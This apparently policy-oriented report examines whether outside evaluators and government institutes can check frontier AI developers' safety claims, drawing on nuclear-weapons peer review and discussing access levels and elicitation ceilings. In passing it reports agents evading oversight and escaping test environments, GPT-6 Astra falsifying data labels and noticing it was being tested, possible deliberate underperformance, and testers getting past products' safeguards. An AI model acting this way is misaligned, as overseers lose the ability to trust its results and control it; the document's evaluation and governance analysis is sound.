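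These dangers are real, but the nuclear laboratories also work for a government that has an interest in hearing that its weapons are sound. A legislature could protect an AI institute's findings from editing, as Congress did with the laboratory directors' annual letters. Institutes from several countries could also test a model jointly. This would make it harder for one government to suppress a result, unless the institutes all relied on the same access to the model.

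In a November 2026 letter, UK AISI warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and cited it to Parliament the same day. Few private evaluators could reach a head of government so directly. The letter was an easy test of the institute's independence, however, because the warning supported Burnham's effort to secure an international agreement on AI.

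### A public laboratory that trains its own models

Governments compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. UK AISI has recruited people from leading AI companies and can offer early access to many developers' models, classified briefings and a public purpose. But its staff mostly study models that other people have trained, whereas Livermore's scientists design warheads themselves. A more ambitious proposal is for governments to own a laboratory that trains frontier models.

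Ian Hogarth described one version in the Financial Times in 2023, before he became chair of UK AISI. Research towards the most powerful AI would move to a highly secure facility, which he called an island, and would be illegal elsewhere. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory jointly funded by many countries. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a plan for one in Europe. These proposals are mainly about who should develop AI, but such a laboratory could also check private developers. Its staff would know from experience how training goes wrong, and could try to reproduce a disputed result with a model whose whole history they knew.

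Cost is the most obvious obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations expected its proposed version to need tens of billions of euros in the first few years. A laboratory that spent €10 billion a year would cost more than 100 times as much as UK AISI does now. If politicians later cut the laboratory's budget, its models would fall behind, and its experience might no longer apply to the systems it was meant to judge.

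Critics can also object that the laboratory would add another competitor to a dangerous race and give the state a powerful technology with few outside checks. Private developers might treat it as a rival and withhold their training records from it, as they already do from one another. Hogarth's island proposal would avoid the race by banning private competitors, but would also leave the public laboratory without a peer.

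Governments could start more cheaply by training smaller models to study particular faults, or by using laboratories they already own. In the United States, the Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, the Energy Department's national laboratories, industry and universities, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Its purpose is to use AI for science, so checking developers' safety predictions would be a new task for it. Smaller models would give public researchers practice in training models and looking for hidden faults, but they could not show whether a dangerous ability appears only in the largest models.

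## The case for giving outside checks little weight

Sceptics of outside checks on AI developers complain that the public learns much less from a favourable verdict than it might seem, whether the verdict comes from a rival, an evaluator or a government institute. Few people want the checks to stop. Even Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, one of the blunter critics quoted in Global Security Mag, would rather have METR working inside Anthropic than not.

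### No archive of outcomes

Los Alamos can run today's code on an old warhead design and compare the result with what instruments recorded when the warhead exploded. After enough comparisons, its scientists know roughly how large the code's errors tend to be, at least for yield. Livermore can do the same with its own code. When the two laboratories agree about a weapon, each is relying on a method with a known record of accuracy.

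AI assessors also run many tests, but most are closer to the laboratories' simulations than to their explosions. There are few equivalents of an explosion, meaning cases where a capable model had a real chance to do serious harm and saw no sign that anyone was watching, and where people later established what it had done.

Without data on outcomes, nobody can say how often an assessor clears a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a serious hidden fault and that an assessor clears 95 per cent of the sound models. The chance that a cleared model is faulty is under 3 per cent if the assessor also clears 10 per cent of the faulty ones, but about 17 per cent if it clears 80 per cent of them, which is only slightly below the 20 per cent chance before the check. The clean report would look the same in both cases. A second assessor's agreement would not show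 which case applies, because both assessors might share a mistaken assumption, such as that a deceptive model has to write its plans down.

The objection is weaker for claims about capability, because users and attackers keep working on a model after its release and may soon show that a claimed limit was too low. It is strongest for claims about how a model will behave when it has a chance to do harm.

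One partial substitute for an archive is the growing list of incidents. GovAI describes agents that evaded oversight, escaped from closed test environments and reached outside systems before anyone independent had properly examined the developers' safeguards. An assessor could check whether its tests would have predicted each incident. But the list includes only faults that somebody noticed, so it is more useful for showing that a method failed than for measuring how often it succeeds.

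Assessors can also make predictions about the next model and publish the results. UK AISI, for example, wrongly forecast that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest network. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. All of these forecasts underestimated AI, but there are too few to show how well calibrated any forecaster is. They also concern what models can do and how fast they improve, which is easier to score than whether a model would betray its developer.

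A developer could also train a model with a hidden fault and see whether assessors find it. This would measure how often they miss that kind of fault, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the evaluator Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. This is a good reason not to ignore evaluations, since developers have no record of outcomes either, but it does less to show how much confidence the results deserve.

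### Results that may not carry over

Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several agents working together, adds new sources of variation at each step, so Reuel thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI becomes more complex. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who evaluate AI at METR, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

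One remedy is to test the real product as an attacker would use it. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office did this covertly in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they got past all four products' safeguards and obtained usable attack-planning information from each in under 12 hours. The setting was realistic, but GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials for statistical significance. GAO published the report in November, months after the tests.

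Developers use the same argument when a result is unwelcome. Vals, an evaluator in San Francisco, ran simulations in which AI models misidentified civilians and a school as military targets, and Anthropic's models did worst. Anthropic replied that Vals had assessed image recognition, not the model's competence or involvement in any real military operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. This caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to tests that Anthropic's models pass.

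Doubt that tests carry over is a stronger reason to discount reassuring findings than alarming ones, because even GAO's few successes were enough to show that someone could get past the safeguards.

### Six people in a large company

After METR's staff gained access to Anthropic, Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been scrutinized for decades. He expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own evaluations. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but their work gives no real assurance about the rest.

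Earlier projects were smaller still. According to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March 2026. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo's current project at OpenAI involves six people for four months. He objects that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

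Even so, the single METR employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. A small team also does not need to read every transcript. A random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one example of a problem that affects 1 in 100, whether the company holds a hundred thousand transcripts or a billion. For the same chance of finding a problem that affects one in a million, the team would need about 3 million transcripts and would have to rely on AI to read them. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage. It also works only if the assessors draw the sample themselves from complete records.

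GovAI proposes to address the problem of scale by making assessments continuous and involving several organisations where one lacks the necessary expertise. Krell's test is whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded staff as its models become more capable.

People inside the companies once had a more basic doubt about whether outsiders could do the checking at all. In 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that he knew of no third party that could do a real audit of the company, and he disagreed that not having one showed a lack of ambition. Someone from METR replied that METR was short of staff and could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. The same person thought the developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that Anthropic could do substantially more.

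Since then, METR has worked inside Anthropic with private data. GovAI also cites an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the measure's rules, though the audit need not include model testing. The obstacles of 2024 have shrunk but not disappeared. METR still has trouble hiring, and its access still depends on Anthropic.

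### Credit that a check has not earned

A weak check may be worse than none if people treat it as a strong one. In the invented example above, someone who assumes the assessor misses few faults would put the risk from a cleared model at 3 per cent when it was 17 per cent. METR worried about this in 2024, when it was trying to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public of anything really concerning.

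METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with 10 business days of API access, before the model's release in September. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. METR stated that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model could easily assume it had done both.

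Evaluators' main defence is to publish these limits. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, although OpenAI had agreed to five, NPR reported. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Anyone who reads the disclosure can discount the result, but most customers and legislators will probably hear only that an outside body tested the model.

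To do harm, a weak check must also change what somebody does. If a developer would have released the model anyway, the check did not cause the release, but it may still reassure customers or make legislators less willing to pass a law. The effect on legislators seems more serious. According to NPR, the White House accord of September, which promised outside auditors, signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. If those auditors turn out to be weak, the public will have given up a stronger check for a weaker one, at least for a time.

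In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. On this view, giving reviewers more access would improve a weak check. The sceptics could accept that and still ask whether developers act on what reviewers find. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

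### Whether outside findings change releases

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often developers respond to outside findings. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They classified 211 findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in a particular developer's models, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no public statement in which the company credited the finding and described a specific and proportionate remedy. They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but with binding action in only one case.

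Developers may have responded to some of the other 86 per cent of serious findings, because the researchers could count only public responses that named their cause. Anthropic settled several of METR's objections to its risk reports in private. It can also be hard to tell whether a report caused a change. After the Vals report, Anthropic said that it had already been developing additional safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether the report hastened them. Casper does not oppose outside testing, and also contributed to GovAI's case for embedded assessments.

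A search up to early December 2026 found no clear case of an independent evaluator's finding delaying a release. The clearest case of an outside finding altering a release came after the model was public, and the finding came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also trains its own models. Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. After their warning reached the White House, the finding led to the export controls of June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes officials spending hours on a Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

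Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July after training a new safety classifier, a filter that detects and blocks certain requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop reported that CAISI stress-tested the new safeguards. Anthropic expected them to block more harmless coding requests too. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

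The outside finding led to a suspension, a new safeguard and a government retest within about three weeks, but the evidence behind it may not have been especially strong. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who reviewed the Amazon report, told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the research was narrow and had uncovered no new risks in real-world code. The finding had such an effect because it reached officials willing to use export controls. Most evaluators have no such access to officials, and a system that depends on it may act on a minor finding while a serious one goes unanswered.

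There may be other cases that the public cannot see. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained that the US government has a secret framework for evaluating which frontier models developers can release. A freedom of information request had produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed little of the framework.

Some proposals would make developers' responses easier to track. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document what it did about a finding and why. The assessor would then retest the system, including for new faults introduced by the correction. GovAI wants developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, and assessors to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. Retesting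 would also give assessors a modest track record, because each retest would show whether a correction they had judged adequate worked.

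## Whether an assessor must build frontier models to be a peer

Of the organisations that might check a developer's safety predictions, only rival developers train frontier models. Whether the others can be peers depends on what people can learn from training a model but not from testing it and reading about it.

One side of the dispute holds that builders know a great deal that nobody writes down and that people who only read documents never learn. Someone who has trained many models may sense how a change in the rewards will alter a model's behaviour, or recognise that a surprising score comes from a broken tool. The other side holds that criticising work takes less expertise than doing it, since a reviewer can show that an experiment does not support its conclusion without being able to run a better one.

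### What builders know and what critics can learn

People have long made the builders' argument about nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that design depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. If the designers retired without training successors, anyone who resumed the work would have to reinvent part of it. According to the National Academies, designers gained some of their judgement by comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests.

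However, the National Academies acknowledge that the weapons laboratories no longer directly exercise their full design expertise. Livermore can still redo Los Alamos's calculations, so a peer apparently does not have to keep building and exploding new warheads.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, provides evidence that an assessor need not be a builder. He could not do the physicists' calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions. Nine other physicists read the unsigned answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability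 to discuss a field competently without practising it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees.

In a later test with eight new questions, gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins 25 marks out of 32 and gave their own colleagues an average of 27. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19. Long contact with the field seems to have mattered more than general training in physics. If AI is similar, an evaluator who has worked alongside developers for years may understand frontier training better than a computer science professor who has not. But Collins is one person, and talking like an expert is easier than finding a mistake the experts have missed.

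### Four parts of competence

The dispute is easier to settle for particular tasks than for competence as a whole.

| Task | What the assessor has to do | Does it take experience of large-scale training? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result | Run the same test on the same model and get the same score | No, but it takes access to the model and details of the set-up |
| Improving on the developer's elicitation | Find prompts, tools or further training that raise the score | Not for prompts and tools, but often for further training |
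| Judging training decisions | Predict how a change in data or rewards will affect behaviour | Often, especially if the effect appears only in large models |
| Spotting errors in an argument | Find conclusions that the evidence does not support, and missing risks | No, but it takes knowledge of the subject |

Reproducing a result can still be hard. According to the website Nexairi, the researcher Borislav Mavrin tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a programming benchmark and got 60.4 per cent, close to the 60.7 per cent OpenAI had published. Mavrin first had to work out how the model used its tools, which OpenAI had not documented. The match suggests that OpenAI reported its score accurately, but it does not rule out that the model could score higher.

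Outsiders have a good record of spotting errors in arguments. METR did so with Anthropic's staff survey, and other outsiders found faults in weapons work. According to METR, outside reviewers have also found unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems. The harder cases for outsiders are elicitation by further training and decisions about how to train a model in the first place.

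### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. An attacker could use this further training, called fine-tuning, to remove the models' safeguards or teach them dangerous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do the same before the release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking exercises. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. This helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

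METR and other outside reviewers had examined the method in advance. METR (2025) saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. It then questioned the researchers and made 17 recommendations, 6 of which it classed as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the scope to changes it could make within 14 business days, so METR could not propose a redesign that would take longer.

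Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten human experts, so the judgement about "High" capability depended heavily on it. METR asked for more checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected faults that had made an earlier version overstate performance, reran all the models, and added training examples in which o3 had deliberately put mistakes into biology protocols. At METR's request, OpenAI also separated tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do, because an attacker can train refusals away.

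OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. It replied that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR's table shows 8 of the 17 recommendations as implemented, whereas OpenAI counted 9. OpenAI also reported adding graphs for both biology and cybersecurity that showed how scores rose with more attempts, but METR mentioned them for only one evaluation.

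OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company declined three recommendations, without saying which reviewer made them:

- One was to let the model attempt each task several times and keep the best answer, in all evaluations. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning signal.
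- The last was to estimate how much gpt-oss could add by answering questions that OpenAI's closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered almost all of the harmless stand-in questions it used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

Anyone who knows the biology tests can judge OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA. But OpenAI's expectation of little gain from repeated attempts is a prediction about an experiment that OpenAI did not run in full and that a peer would have run.

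The builders' argument is strongest on another recommendation, to verify that the fine-tuning worked as well as it could. OpenAI asked its own researchers which settings would give the best performance, and changed some. Poor settings would have left the model weaker than a skilled attacker could make it, so the reassuring result would have been wrong. People who have run many large training jobs are probably the best judges of such settings, and in this case those consulted all worked for OpenAI, whose prediction was under review.

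METR improved the experiments without training a frontier model, although OpenAI had to approve its published account. But METR did not fine-tune gpt-oss itself, so it commented on OpenAI's elicitation and did not independently establish how dangerous the model could become.

### Knowledge of training, and how long it lasts

METR also makes judgements about how developers train their models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured the model's abilities itself, estimating that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes. It also concluded that there had been "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives" since earlier models. That conclusion presumably relied much more on what OpenAI told it. To reach it, METR would need to know both what OpenAI had changed and which changes could make a model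 dangerous.

An assessor that doesn't build frontier models can know enough to ask the right question, as METR did when it asked how Anthropic had trained Claude's written reasoning. Predicting how much a training pressure would change a model is harder, and experience of training models should help most with that.

Outside researchers can get some of this experience by training smaller models or fine-tuning open-weight ones such as gpt-oss. They can change a reward, watch what happens and repeat the experiment, which a reader of training records cannot do. These experiments work well for questions about mechanisms, such as whether a certain kind of reward can ever teach a model to hide its intentions, but less well for predicting how strong the effect will be in a much larger model.

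Weapons scientists have a similar problem with plutonium, because they cannot wait a century to see how it ages. They add an isotope that decays faster, so a sample ages more quickly. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) reports that these samples showed changes in density and strength similar to those in naturally aged plutonium. The laboratories could make this comparison because they had old plutonium, whereas outside AI researchers often have no large model to compare with a small one.

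Evaluators can also hire people who have worked at developers, as METR's founder had, but these hires' knowledge goes out of date. Collins scored well in his second test but found that he had missed a change in the physics over about ten years. He thought the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape disturbances from the air, whereas physicists had come to see tiny ripples in the ground as the serious problem. He had been sure that his answer was right and the physicists' answers were wrong. Collins thought a short conversation could fix such technical gaps, but that it takes years to learn which scientists in a field to take seriously.

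Knowledge of AI training probably goes out of date faster. Someone who left a developer in 2022 has no first-hand experience of training the reasoning models that came later. If former employees had to wait through a long cooling-off period before assessing their old company, much of their knowledge could be outdated by the time they were allowed to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests letting recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit under a lead auditor who does not share their conflicts of interest. Embedded evaluators may also keep their knowledge current by talking to a developer's staff every day, though they could adopt the staff's mistaken assumptions.

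### JASON and the lifetime of plutonium

In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore were estimating how long plutonium pits would last. If pits lasted only a few decades, the United States would soon need to make many new ones. Hemley and colleagues reviewed the estimates in *Pit Lifetime*, written for JASON, a panel of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government and builds no weapons. The NNSA described JASON's work as peer review, but the National Academies later pointed out that JASON's reviewers were not peers in the strict sense because they might not have been able to do the laboratories' work themselves.

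JASON could check the reasoning in detail. The laboratories defined a pit's lifetime as the time at which its performance margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty. If the margin starts at M and falls by S each year, while the uncertainty stays at U, then:

lifetime = (M − U) / S

Suppose the invented warhead has a margin of 3 units, which ageing reduces by 0.005 units a year. If designers treat their errors as independent when combining them, the uncertainty is 2.5 units and the pit lasts 100 years. If they add the errors directly, the uncertainty is 3.5 units and the pit has already failed. Hemley and colleagues warned that, for weapons with low margins, different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes. A reviewer who knows statistics can see this without a plutonium laboratory.

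JASON also used general physics to assess void swelling, in which radiation makes a metal expand by forming tiny cavities. This is a familiar problem in nuclear reactors. The laboratories had seen no sign of it in aged plutonium, and JASON explained from the spacing of the atoms why it would probably never occur there.

For much of the rest, JASON had to trust the laboratories. It worked from briefings between July 2004 and June 2006, and its public report describes no experiments or weapon simulations of its own. It concluded that most types of pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, but this conclusion depended on the laboratories' measurements and computer codes. JASON's top recommendation was to validate the lifetime estimates through peer review within weeks, and the laboratories had largely completed that review by the time the report came out. Scientific American's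 *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* credits JASON's finding with greatly reducing the pressure to resume large-scale pit production.

Some weapons scientists thought JASON had been too reassuring. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018) quotes Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, as disagreeing "significantly" with its findings. Siegfried Hecker, a former director, said scientists at the two laboratories had been under pressure to agree on a position for JASON to review, which left key issues unresolved. Wallace was not a neutral critic, since his laboratory was the only American site able to make pits. But if Hecker was right, the pressure to agree deprived JASON of some of its best evidence. A reviewer who cannot redo the laboratories' calculations especially needs to see where their scientists disagree.

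JASON later became more cautious about the computer codes. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, it still saw no impending problem but warned that the codes might be unreliable for aged pits. It also complained that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that some effects of ageing began to appear after 2010, but not enough to call present performance into question. JASON's near-term conclusion has therefore held up so far in its own judgement, but nobody can yet confirm the 100-year estimates.

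METR is in a similar position when it reviews a risk report without doing its own experiments, but JASON could recommend peer review to two laboratories that could both do it. When METR doubts a measurement made on Anthropic's internal models, no other laboratory has the models and training records needed to repeat it.

### Counting the errors an assessor finds

An assessor's reputation is a poor guide to its competence, especially for people outside the field. When Collins asked social scientists unfamiliar with his work to mark the answers in his second test, they gave nearly the same marks to the physicists, the astronomers, Collins and the other social scientists. Qualifications may not help much either. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* reports that academic rank, formal research training and grant funding do not predict who will review a medical paper well.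 *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that a background in statistics or epidemiology is a better sign, and proposes testing reviewers on specially prepared manuscripts.

Medical researchers have tested how many errors peer reviewers catch. In the trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received three papers, each with nine major errors that the researchers had inserted. They found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses had only small effects. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none. Journal reviewers are mostly volunteers, and professional evaluators who spend weeks on a risk report may do much better, but nobody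 can know without a similar test.

A developer could prepare altered copies of a risk report and its supporting records, with errors that test each part of an assessor's competence. For example, it could:

1. change a score, so that the assessor gets a different result when repeating the test;
2. include an evaluation in which a faulty tool made the model look weaker than it was;
3. leave evidence in the training records of a reward that contradicts the report's account of the training;
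4. draw a conclusion about all future models from tests of one.

A neutral body would keep the list of planted errors and compare it with the assessor's findings. It should also give the assessor some unaltered reports, because an assessor that objects to everything will find every planted error. The developer's own experts could take the same test if they had not worked on the reports. An outside assessor that found about as many errors of each type as they did would have a good claim to be a peer, even if it had never trained a frontier model. An assessor that did well on arguments but badly on training records could still review arguments.

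The test needs many errors to estimate an assessor's detection rate precisely. If the assessor finds 3 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. If it finds 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent. The developer could also include real mistakes that its staff had corrected before publication, since these may be subtler than invented ones.

The same method works with models, and Anthropic has already tried it by giving one a hidden objective for researchers to find. For a capability claim, a developer could train a model to conceal an ability it is known to have, then see whether the assessor can bring it out.

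## How limited access caps what every outside assessor can find

Even an assessor skilled enough to repeat a developer's work depends on the developer for the model and the records. An assessor's elicitation ceiling is the most it can get out of a model with the access, tools, time and money it has. A better team will get closer to that ceiling, but only the developer can grant the additional access that would raise it.

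### The levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send a model requests and look at the outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses it. A finer scale gives a better idea of what an assessor could have found:

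1. With ordinary use, the assessor tests the product that customers get. Filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may leave too few results for a reliable estimate.
2. With safeguards removed, the assessor can tell a refusal from an inability. The developer switches off its filters or supplies a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request.
3. With the raw reasoning text, the assessor may see why a model failed a task, including whether it failed on purpose.
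4. With fine-tuning, the assessor can bring out dormant abilities, which gives a better estimate of the upper limit.
5. With the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values the model computes as it works), the assessor can run more efficient attacks and look for internal signs of deception.
6. With training data and checkpoints, the assessor can trace a fault to a decision the developer made and compare versions of the model.
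7. In conversations with staff, the assessor can ask what the records mean and compare one person's account with another's.

These levels are not strictly ordered. An assessor with the weights but no records cannot judge the training data, and one who reads every record may be unable to run a test. The label "black-box" is also very broad. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to everything in the first three levels and even to sampling from checkpoints. Two assessors could therefore both report black-box access but have had very different chances of finding a problem.

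The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build tools around the model or rerun tests that failed. A team with deep access for only three days can learn little, because it has no time to check that its instruments work. A small computing budget also limits what assessors can find, as UK AISI warned about cyber tests.

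### What assessors received for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and evaluators' own accounts show how much the terms vary, even between assessors of the same model.

| Model | Assessor | What the assessor received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Several organisations | Early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's results; for some, fewer safeguards or the raw reasoning text |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week with the model |
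| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning text, all through an API; a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software; answers to a questionnaire |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Three days with a near-final version, with reasoning text for two of them |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Raw reasoning text, with OpenAI's cyber filters off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days of API access |

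Everything in the table belongs to the first three levels except the checkpoints and the information that OpenAI supplied (some of its own results, the set-up guide and the answers to METR's questionnaire). The embedded access that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in October and November 2026 covers more of the companies' records.

Limited time and access weakened Apollo's findings on GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It also could not tell whether Astra showed more evaluation awareness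 than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had never had access to that model's reasoning. It had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, whose rate was 27.7 per cent at the same setting.

Having more assessors does not make up for missing access. OpenAI lists CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo and the security company Irregular as outside evaluators of GPT-5.5. Yet UK AISI could not properly test the final version of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but UK AISI could not check this before launch.

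### Why agreement says nothing about what lies above the ceiling

Suppose a model could complete 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks after fine-tuning, but no more than 50 per cent with prompts alone (the numbers are invented). The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 60 per cent. It lets outside assessors write prompts but not fine-tune the model. Three skilled teams report scores of 44, 47 and 49 per cent. Their limited access keeps them from finding the 80 per cent score, but a reader may still take their close agreement as strong evidence that the model is below the threshold.

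If c is the ceiling set by the access policy and sᵢ is the score that team i reaches, then:

sᵢ ≤ c, for every team i

The highest score therefore cannot exceed c either, however many teams take part. A fourth or tenth team might raise it from 49 to 50 per cent, but that would not help distinguish a model that can really do 50 per cent of the tasks from one that can do 80 per cent. A less skilled team that could fine-tune the model and scored 65 per cent would be more useful than all the others together.

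The access policy is a common cause of failure, so teams with different funders, tools and opinions may still all miss the same ability. An attacker who stole the weights would not be bound by the policy and could fine-tune the model. Livermore avoids this problem when it assesses a Los Alamos warhead, because its team has a legal right to all the surveillance and test data.

The ceiling only undermines reassuring results, so anyone combining several capability tests should look at the highest valid score, not the average.

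### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still use. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

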